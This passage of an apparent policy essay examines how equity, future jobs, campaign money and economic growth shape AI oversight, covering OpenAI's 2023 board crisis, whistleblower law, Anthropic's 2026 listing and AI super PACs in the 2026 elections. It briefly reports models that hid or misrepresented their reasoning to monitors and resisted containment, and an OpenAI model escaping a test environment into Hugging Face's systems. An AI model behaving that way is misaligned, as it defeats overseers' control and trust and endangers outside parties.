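Six months before the exit agreements became public, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had when they acted together. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

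Many of the signatories had money at stake that week. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and his return was the quickest way to save it. The sale later went ahead at a valuation of more than $80 billion.

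Money alone cannot explain the revolt, because employees without shares would also have had reasons to sign. The directors gave staff almost no details of what Altman had done, and employees complained in the letter that they had received no written evidence despite repeated requests. Many employees admired Altman and feared that the company's work would collapse. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted as a director to remove Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part. Employees also faced pressure from colleagues. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that staff had been led to see only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the destruction of the company. Employees also risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft's chief technology officer had publicly promised them jobs with matching pay.

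Comparing employees with large and small holdings would help separate these explanations, but more than 90% of staff signed, so there was little variation to study. Money probably made people sign faster and in greater numbers. It seems less likely that most of them would have supported the directors without the tender offer, given how little the directors told them.

It is also uncertain whether the revolt harmed safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Toner, however, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI had designed its board so that people without a financial interest could overrule the pursuit of profit, and its independent directors held no equity. Whatever their reasons for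 dismissing the chief executive, their legal power to do so depended in practice on employees who held equity.

### Employees who spoke anyway

Equity does not reliably silence employees, since many with valuable shares have warned the public. In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to stop using economic benefits to punish criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and to accept public disclosure when other channels failed.

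The signatures on the letter suggest that the fear was real. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of either company to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind. This pattern is consistent with a fear of losing unvested equity, but also with the ordinary fear of losing a job or colleagues' trust.

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a series of further warnings in February 2026, when OpenAI also closed a team created to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers used milder words in public than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues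 who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models, said concern generally rose with seniority.

Hubinger and Marks wrote this about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, when bad publicity could have cost shareholders money. If Marks is right about seniority, the employees with the most equity are also the most worried. That contradicts the simple theory that people believe whatever protects their wealth. However, his remark is one insider's impression, and senior staff also know more about the unreleased models.

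This counter-evidence has limits. Axios noted critics' argument that frightening claims advertise a product's power and invite rules that favour established companies. A general warning about AI is also less risky for its author than an accusation against an employer. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger said he thought Anthropic was trying its best, and that Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep building. Someone who supports a company that is racing ahead could make either statement. A stronger test of independence is whether current employees will call a specific decision by their own managers unsafe.

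Employees came closer to that in November 2026, though anonymously. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety.

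An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The report relies on two dozen sources, not all of whom worked at the two companies, so it cannot show what share of the two workforces agrees with them. But it is good evidence that large equity holdings have not stopped employees from developing serious doubts, or kept those doubts from reaching journalists. The sources' anonymity suggests that people still expected to be penalized for expressing them openly.

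Resignation doesn't always end a person's economic dependence either. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. An employee who hopes to make a similar move can freely criticise one developer but has reason to be careful about criticising the industry as a whole.

### What the 2026 listings change

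By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to list their shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic listed first, and announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The listing changes the value of employees' equity and the company's control over it.

Employees who can sell their shares take less financial risk when they speak out. An engineer who has sold $4 million of shares no longer depends on the next tender offer and can live for years without a salary. Anthropic's employees cannot yet sell most of their shares. They could sell 10% on the first trading day, according to the German financial site FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic* (2026). Further blocks become available between December 2026 and early February 2027, and another 1.7 billion shares after the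 company reports its annual results, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which cites the prospectus. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, and the founders may have to wait up to a year, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

During these months employees have a strong common interest in a high share price. They hold about 2.9 billion options and other units, so a $1 fall in the price costs them about $2.9 billion, or roughly $550,000 per employee on average. Canelakes reported that the stock opened at $111.50 and stood at $87.64 after three sessions. Someone who publishes a damaging account of a safety failure before the lock-up ends may therefore face angry colleagues as well as managers. Insider trading law may also prevent an employee who knows of a serious undisclosed problem from selling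 until it becomes public, so the people with the most to report may have to keep their financial stake the longest.

Listing can increase what employees stand to lose by speaking out, even after the lock-up ends. The engineer with options on 50,000 unvested shares at $3 would have had $500,000 to lose when the shares were worth $13, compared with $4 million at $83. Early staff whose equity has mostly vested become freer, while recent recruits with large unvested grants become more dependent, unless the share price falls. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asked on the day of the listing how it would affect whether employees stay. If the freest employees leave, those with the most to lose by speaking out will make up a larger proportion of the remaining staff.

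Executives face pressure too. The need to deliver profits will test Anthropic's commitment to put humanity's benefit first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven founders have some protection from shareholders because the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. But the founders are still very large owners themselves.

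Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put the founders' holdings at about $99 billion at the last private price. At the listing price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion. Canelakes noted that the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

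If the founders keep their pledge, each will still have about $4 billion, down from $20 billion. In the previous section's model, with a company worth $1 trillion, this reduction changes the preferred level of strictness much only for a very public-spirited founder. For example, a founder willing to give up $1 whenever society gained $250 would prefer 17% of the best level of strictness with $20 billion in shares, and about 50% with $4 billion. The calculation also leaves out an unselfish reason to want the shares to keep their value, which is that the founder may expect the donated $16 billion to do great good.

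Employees who hold equity in an AI developer also depend on its share price. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation programme, in which the company contributes up to three shares for each one they pledge. Some of these donations may go to AI safety groups, which would then depend on the share price too.

### Surveys of industry and academic researchers

In two surveys, AI experts at companies were less critical of the industry than those at universities. In 2024 the Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The *NLP Community Metasurvey*, a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, found that academics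 were more likely than industry researchers to agree that private companies had too much influence over the field, although most industry researchers agreed too.

These gaps would appear if a salary or shares made people judge their employer more kindly, but also if people who already trusted companies were more willing to work for them, or if insiders knew of precautions that academics could not see. Pew's private-sector group was much broader than the staff of a few AI developers, and trust in companies is only a rough guide to a person's views on catastrophic risk. To isolate the effect of money, a survey would have to follow the same researchers before and after they joined a developer and record how much equity they held.

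### Whistleblower protection

Someone who reports a danger can lose a job, unvested shares and future work in the industry. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce these losses by banning retaliation and letting workers claim compensation. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, explain that the United States has no single federal law of this kind. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only by government employees. Private-sector workers are generally protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws require the report to be about a violation of law.

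During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body. Running the test may not have been illegal, even though a model that might escape is dangerous.

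Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the timing may lead other employees to suspect that she was dismissed for objecting.

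Employees gain some legal protection when a developer lists on the stock market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so an Anthropic employee who believes the company has misled investors about a safety problem now has a clearer claim. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people whose information leads to large penalties, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, forbids agreements that obstruct reports to it. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. But these laws mainly protect investors, so they may not help an employee who reports a catastrophic risk that the developer has openly disclosed to shareholders.

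The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. It would also ban contracts that commit workers in advance to settling disputes in private arbitration. A worker who suffers retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. For someone with a large unvested share grant, the value of this remedy would depend heavily on whether a court also compensated them for the lost shares.

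The bill would protect reports to the government, to Congress and inside the company. It would give less protection to someone who, like Coxon, warned the public directly. The public would therefore depend on officials to act on the reports they receive, and some officials have financial ties of their own.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups have supported it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive severance agreements at AI companies as a reason for the bill. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment also covers contractors. The National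 Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, was still campaigning for the Act in October. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still arguing over other parts of the defence bill in mid-November. If the Act does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

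California acted sooner with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It bans large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected legal violation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify.

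New York's general employment law is broader in this respect, since it protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anonymity can protect unvested equity better than a lawsuit, because a company cannot easily punish someone it has not identified. It works less well in a small team where only three or four people knew about the problem.

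The European Union has extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI, from August 2026. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors and shareholders. Once a worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. No contract can waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not prevent a protected report. As in most American states, the report must concern a breach of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger can be a breach.

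Unlike the American bill, the directive also protects people who go public when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco, because American courts would decide any dispute over dismissal or unvested shares.

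## Officials and legislators: shares, future jobs and campaign money

A warning from inside an AI developer protects the public only if an official or legislator acts on it. Some officials and legislators own shares in AI companies, some may want to work for one later, and many legislators have to consider how AI money could affect their next election. Most research on whether such ties change decisions concerns banks, patents and federal contracts. The evidence on AI is mainly documented ties and the results of one very expensive election.

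### Shares and votes in Congress

Members of Congress must disclose their investments, so researchers can compare what members own with how they vote. *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose, 2020) makes this comparison for five votes in the House of Representatives. Two of the votes loosened financial regulation, and the other three, all in 2008, concerned rescues of banks and carmakers. The researchers and their assistants coded more than 100,000 assets from disclosure forms. They estimated whether members with shares in the companies that stood to gain were more likely to vote yes, after allowing for party, ideology, wealth, campaign contributions and the economy of the member's district.

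The table compares a member who owned none of the relevant shares with one whose holding was one standard deviation above the average, a large but not extreme amount.

| House vote | Shares measured | Increase in the chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Letting banks and insurers combine, 1999 | Citicorp or Travelers | 1.1 percentage points |
| Loosening the rules on derivatives, 2000 | Five large banks | No clear effect |
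| Bank rescue, 2008 (first vote, failed) | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 percentage points |
| Bank rescue, 2008 (second vote, passed) | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 percentage points |
| Car industry rescue, 2008 | General Motors or Ford | 8 percentage points |

These effects are modest, and most are statistically weak. Based on the paper's standard errors, only the car rescue result would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Peterson and Grose also warn that they found associations, because legislators do not receive shares at random. A member who thinks well of banks may both buy bank shares and vote to rescue banks. They cite an older study of farm investments that found no direct effect on votes about agriculture. However, a separate study of the bank rescue, summarised by London Business School, also matched votes with disclosed finances and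 linked support for the rescue to members' own investments in the banks.

Even if shares did change some votes in 2008, the public may have benefited. Many economists believe that the bank rescue prevented a deeper crisis. If they are right, members with bank shares had a private reason to vote for the right policy, and their conflict of interest did not make policy worse for the public.

Peterson and Grose expect private interests to matter most on complicated questions where voters have no settled view, because a legislator can then present a self-interested vote as good for constituents. Technical rules for testing AI models fit this description well, but data centres fit it less well because people who live near one usually have a settled view of it.

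Shares may also help politicians and companies exchange favours. A company cannot sue a politician who accepts its campaign money and then does nothing for it. Tahoun (2014), in *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress*, proposed that owning the company's shares makes it more believable that the politician will return the favour, because a politician who harmed the company would lose money too.

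In the working-paper version of the study, Tahoun examined members' holdings in 642 companies from 2004 to 2007. Members' ownership was about 33% higher in companies that contributed to their campaigns than in those that did not, after accounting for factors such as familiarity and distance. Companies where ownership and contributions were most closely linked also received more government contracts. When members sold their shares in a company, it tended to stop contributing to them, unless they sat on a committee with power over it. Members under investigation for ethics violations favoured contributors' shares before the investigation began, but not afterwards.

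Several of these findings are hard to explain by shared geography or outlook alone, especially that contributions stopped after a politician sold a company's shares. But a politician who is falling out with a company for some other reason might sell its shares and lose its support at about the same time. Hainmueller and Eggers (2014), in *Political capital*, also found that members invested disproportionately in contributors and local companies, but described them as rather mediocre investors. That counts against the popular belief that members make large profits from inside knowledge. It is weaker evidence about their votes, because a member may work hard to protect a share that is doing badly, as many bank shares were in 2008.

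Jason Ridge and colleagues found that members of Congress from both parties had substantial holdings in companies that their legislative work affected, according to the University of Arkansas' *Study Shows Expanding Conflict-of-Interest Problem in Congress*.

### AI holdings in the administration and Congress

President Trump's disclosed investments in data centre companies grew sharply in 2025, the year he returned to office. His holdings in eleven companies that own, run or equip data centres rose from between $86,000 and $415,000 at the end of 2024 to between $2.9 million and $9.5 million a year later, according to *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock*, by the watchdog group CREW. The disclosure forms give values as ranges, and CREW's totals exclude Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which would add tens of millions of dollars. In July 2025 Trump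 ordered his administration to speed up permits for data centres, and he has often promoted them on social media.

CREW counted 292 trades by Trump in the eleven companies since he took office, but he has maintained that outside brokers choose his trades. If so, he did not use advance knowledge of a favourable order to pick shares. He can still know what he owns and which policies would raise its value. Recent presidents avoided this by using a blind trust, in which an independent manager invests the money without telling the owner what the trust holds. Trump has not done so, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026), which also said that his family's businesses had become increasingly intertwined with the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow the technology down.

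None of this shows that the holdings changed a decision. The Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI in its 2024 platform, when Trump's investments in the eleven companies were still small. Politicians who own no such shares also try to attract data centres for the jobs and tax revenue. In 2026 Trump's administration delayed or restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a step that someone who cared only about AI share prices would have had reason to avoid.

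It can be hard to work out which policy an official's investments favour, as with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said that government service had cost him money. He had sold some of his holdings, and ethics waivers let him work on AI policy while he kept others.

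A count of companies does not show how much money was at stake. Companies that build products on someone else's AI also have different interests from the developers that sell it, because they benefit from cheap models and may lose from rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. An investor in small AI companies would have a financial reason to make that accusation, but a critic could also make it sincerely, based on Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

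Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, owned a stake in xAI and sold it in early 2026, after the Pentagon had agreed to use xAI's models. He also led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, a rival of xAI, and those talks broke down in February. His stake could have been a reason to be strict with Anthropic rather than lenient. The sale ended the conflict of interest, but its timing does not show whether the stake had affected any earlier decision.

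The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the US government's main body for testing AI models. More than one in four of the senior officials Trump appointed there have apparent conflicts of interest, according to *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence. The figure covers conflicts of interest in general, not just ties to AI developers, and doesn't measure how often they affect officials' decisions.

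The best-known AI holdings in Congress are shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In July 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's husband, Paul, sold 25,000 Nvidia shares at a loss of about $341,000, days before the House voted to subsidise chip manufacturing. Her spokesman said that her husband did not discuss trades with her beforehand and had sold to stop misinformation about the shares. She voted for the subsidies, as did almost every other Democrat, so her vote is not evidence that the family's investments influenced her. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat whose grandfather co-founded the chip company Qualcomm, voted "present", in effect recusing herself.

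### Going easy on a future employer, or showing off

Officials can sell their shares to remove a conflict of interest, but they can't do the same with the prospect of a future job at an AI developer. Disclosure forms don't list a job that nobody has offered yet, and the official may not think of it as a financial interest. Senior American civil servants earn roughly $200,000 a year. Someone who joined a leading developer today would receive far less equity than its early staff did, but the offer could still be worth more than many years of government pay.

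Economists disagree about how the prospect of an industry job affects an official's work. Officials might treat a possible employer gently to win its goodwill. Or they might enforce the rules aggressively, because doing so demonstrates their skill and teaches them things that employers will pay for. In that case, the prospect of a job would strengthen oversight, at least until the official left.

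Patent examiners provide some of the clearest evidence of leniency toward future employers. In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, some of whom later joined law firms that file patent applications. Examiners approved applications from the firms that later hired them roughly 13% to 18% more often than one would otherwise expect. A firm might hire examiners who already admired its work, so the economists also looked at firms that could have hired an examiner but did not. Examiners were more generous to firms in places where they were likely to want to work, which the economists inferred partly from where the examiners had gone to university. Patents granted through this leniency received fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

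A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American securities law, found that lawyers who later left for private law firms had, on average, been tougher than their colleagues. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 of the commission's lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the commission recovered, whether the case led to criminal proceedings and whether the commission charged the chief executive. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington, where many of the firms that defend companies against the commission have offices.

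Differences between the two jobs may explain the results. A lawyer wins difficult cases in public, where the opposing defence firms see how good that lawyer is. These firms also profit from strict enforcement, because frightened companies hire more lawyers. A patent examiner works on thousands of routine applications that hardly anyone reviews. Refusing a weak one impresses few people and annoys the firm that filed it.

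Both groups mostly went to law firms, whereas an AI official may go to work for the company the rules restrict. A developer has less reason than a defence law firm to welcome strict enforcement. There are also only a few leading developers, so an official who offends two or three of them loses much of the market for their skills. These differences make leniency more likely in AI than in securities law, particularly among officials who write rules or award contracts out of public view.

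The prospect of an industry job affects technical testing differently. A researcher at a government institute who finds a dangerous flaw that a developer's own staff missed has shown a skill that developers want. Publishing the flaw may improve the researcher's job prospects, even if the company dislikes the publicity. This incentive is weaker when the main question is whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a release, because strictness on that question costs the developer money and demonstrates less technical ability.

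People already move between government and AI developers in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, some months after the institute agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic. Others moved into government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of its British counterpart, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became the British institute's chief technology officer.

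Rishi Sunak was the most senior official to make such a move. As prime minister he founded the British institute in 2023, and in October 2025 he became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs noted a risk that he could give the companies unfair access to government, and set conditions against lobbying. Sunak said he would give his earnings to a charity he had founded with his wife. Donating the earnings removes most of the financial motive for the advice he gives now, though a paid role can also bring influence and useful contacts.

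It is impossible to tell from these careers whether anyone was lenient. Sunak's government declined to rush into binding rules on AI, which would please a future employer, but it also created one of the few public bodies able to test developers' models. Detecting an effect would require comparing officials who later joined developers with colleagues who handled similar decisions but did not join one. The institutes are too young, and their staffs too small, for a study as large as the one on patent examiners.

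Former employees of developers bring knowledge that a testing institute can hardly do without. They may also remain loyal to their old employers or still own equity in them, and those who own equity have the same conflict of interest as any other official with shares. When the British government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became its institute, it had him sell his personal stakes in companies that built the most general AI models. The government had no similar way to remove his friendships in the industry or his prospects of returning to it.

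### How campaign money influences legislators

Campaign money affects whether legislators keep their seats, so it can influence even those who own no shares and want no other job. Companies and rich donors often give it to super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The threat of spending can be as useful as spending. A legislator who knows that a group has $100 million and spends against its opponents may drop a bill before the group buys any advertisements.

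Research on other industries has found clearer evidence that money gets legislators' attention than that it changes their votes. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. All of the supporters were political donors, but the group told only some randomly chosen offices this. Members of Congress and senior staff attended three to four times as often when the office knew that donors were coming.

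In four of the five votes that Peterson and Grose studied, members who had received more campaign money from the industry were more likely to vote for the bill that helped it. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because donors prefer to support politicians who already agree with them.

### The AI campaign groups of 2026

The AI groups copied a model the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. That industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund, spent heavily against the industry's critics and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

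Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April 2026, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). The network's spokesman told Pluribus News, in a report carried by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), that separate rules in every state would make it very difficult to combine protection with innovation. That is a reasonable policy argument, even though the donors would also profit if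 it prevailed.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in the Public First network. Sledge notes that Anthropic forbade the use of its money on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. Anthropic's donation can still indirectly support election spending, because it can pay for issue campaigns and leave other donors' money free for elections.

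Legislators who rely on pro-safety campaign money may therefore depend on an AI developer too. The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight mirrored the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules and also benefit if its rivals find them harder to meet. A legislator who depended on Public First might support a good testing law but hesitate to back a rule that would hurt Anthropic in particular.

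The Guardrails Alliance drew money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions. It and another group, Tomorrow Together, tried to make AI-industry money a liability for candidates who accepted it. The Arizona Capitol Times reported that super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million.

Voters could not always tell that a campaign had anything to do with AI. Before the March primary in Texas, an advertisement from a group belonging to Leading the Future praised the Republican candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned investment in technology to defeat China but did not explicitly refer to AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such advertisements can help elect a grateful legislator without persuading anyone that AI needs less regulation. Brad Carson, a founder of Public First, told NOTUS that the other side had twice as much money but only 15% of public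 opinion. If he is right, the other side has a good reason to campaign on subjects other than AI.

### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. According to Fortune (2026), Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him and pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had no large AI backer and said he would not take his cues from either company. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

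Each side could find something encouraging in the result. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, who had written an AI safety law, and his loss might discourage other legislators from writing one. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash had lifted him. Calvin also argued on Encode AI's website that Leading the Future had frightened politicians when it entered the race, but that they did not seem to fear it much by the end. He had an interest in spreading that view, because the group can deter politicians from regulating AI only if they fear it. Because both sides spent so much and the winner was a strong candidate, this one race cannot show what the money achieved.

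### What the November results showed

A campaign group can make itself look powerful by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this for Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in primaries had won and one had lost, but this shows little about the group's influence unless we know how many of them needed its help.

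The AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, then became more careful. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of official filings. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

In the general election, industry money did badly in competitive races. Stan reported that Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) counts this as the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered. Gage also counts two House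 races, both of which the group lost.

Pro-safety groups did better than industry-backed groups and also spent more. Gage puts pro-safety spending at $44.4 million, including spending by groups hostile to AI companies, and industry-backed spending at $27.9 million. Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, including one they both opposed, and all ten lost.

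The national swing to the Democrats probably explains more of these results than AI money does. Public First supported candidates from both parties. Gage lists four of its Democrats who won competitive or open races and four of its Republicans who lost. The main exception among its Republicans was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer while Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and Moskowitz won. If voters had chosen mainly on AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done better. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate, because most of the candidates the successful groups opposed were Republicans.

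Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. However, in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both can be true, because people may care strongly about data centres and still vote for their usual party. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures about them. Those votes are good evidence of public feeling about construction, noise and electricity bills, but much weaker evidence of what voters think about testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

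The results could still change how legislators behave. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry money less, and thinks a strong law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass early in 2027. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. But election results cannot show how many bills legislators weakened or never introduced while the threat still seemed serious. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028, so members of the new Congress will vote on AI laws knowing that it may spend against them in their next campaign.

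## National governments as shareholders, customers and beneficiaries of AI growth

Legislators who don't own AI shares, want an industry job or fear a super PAC still need the economy to grow. Voters tend to punish governments for recessions, and tax revenue falls when companies and workers earn less. Where AI accounts for much of a country's growth, its government has a reason to avoid rules that would slow the industry, whichever party is in power. In 2026 American politicians also discussed having the government own part of the developers it regulates, which would tie it to the industry more directly.

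### How the need for investment restrains governments

Structural dependence works through decisions that companies make for ordinary business reasons. Suppose a government proposes that developers test every new model for six months before release. Developers expect lower profits, so they order fewer chips and postpone some data centres. Builders lose work, share prices fall and the next growth figures come in lower than expected. Ministers then weaken the rule or, as Lindblom argued, foresee these effects and never propose it.

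The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined this argument with a mathematical model in "Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (1988). They found that once a policy is in place, governments have more freedom than the theory suggests. A government can tax the profits that owners spend on themselves and exempt those they reinvest, which gives owners no reason to invest less. But when owners expect a new tax, they take money out before it takes effect, so investment falls even if the tax itself would not have reduced it.

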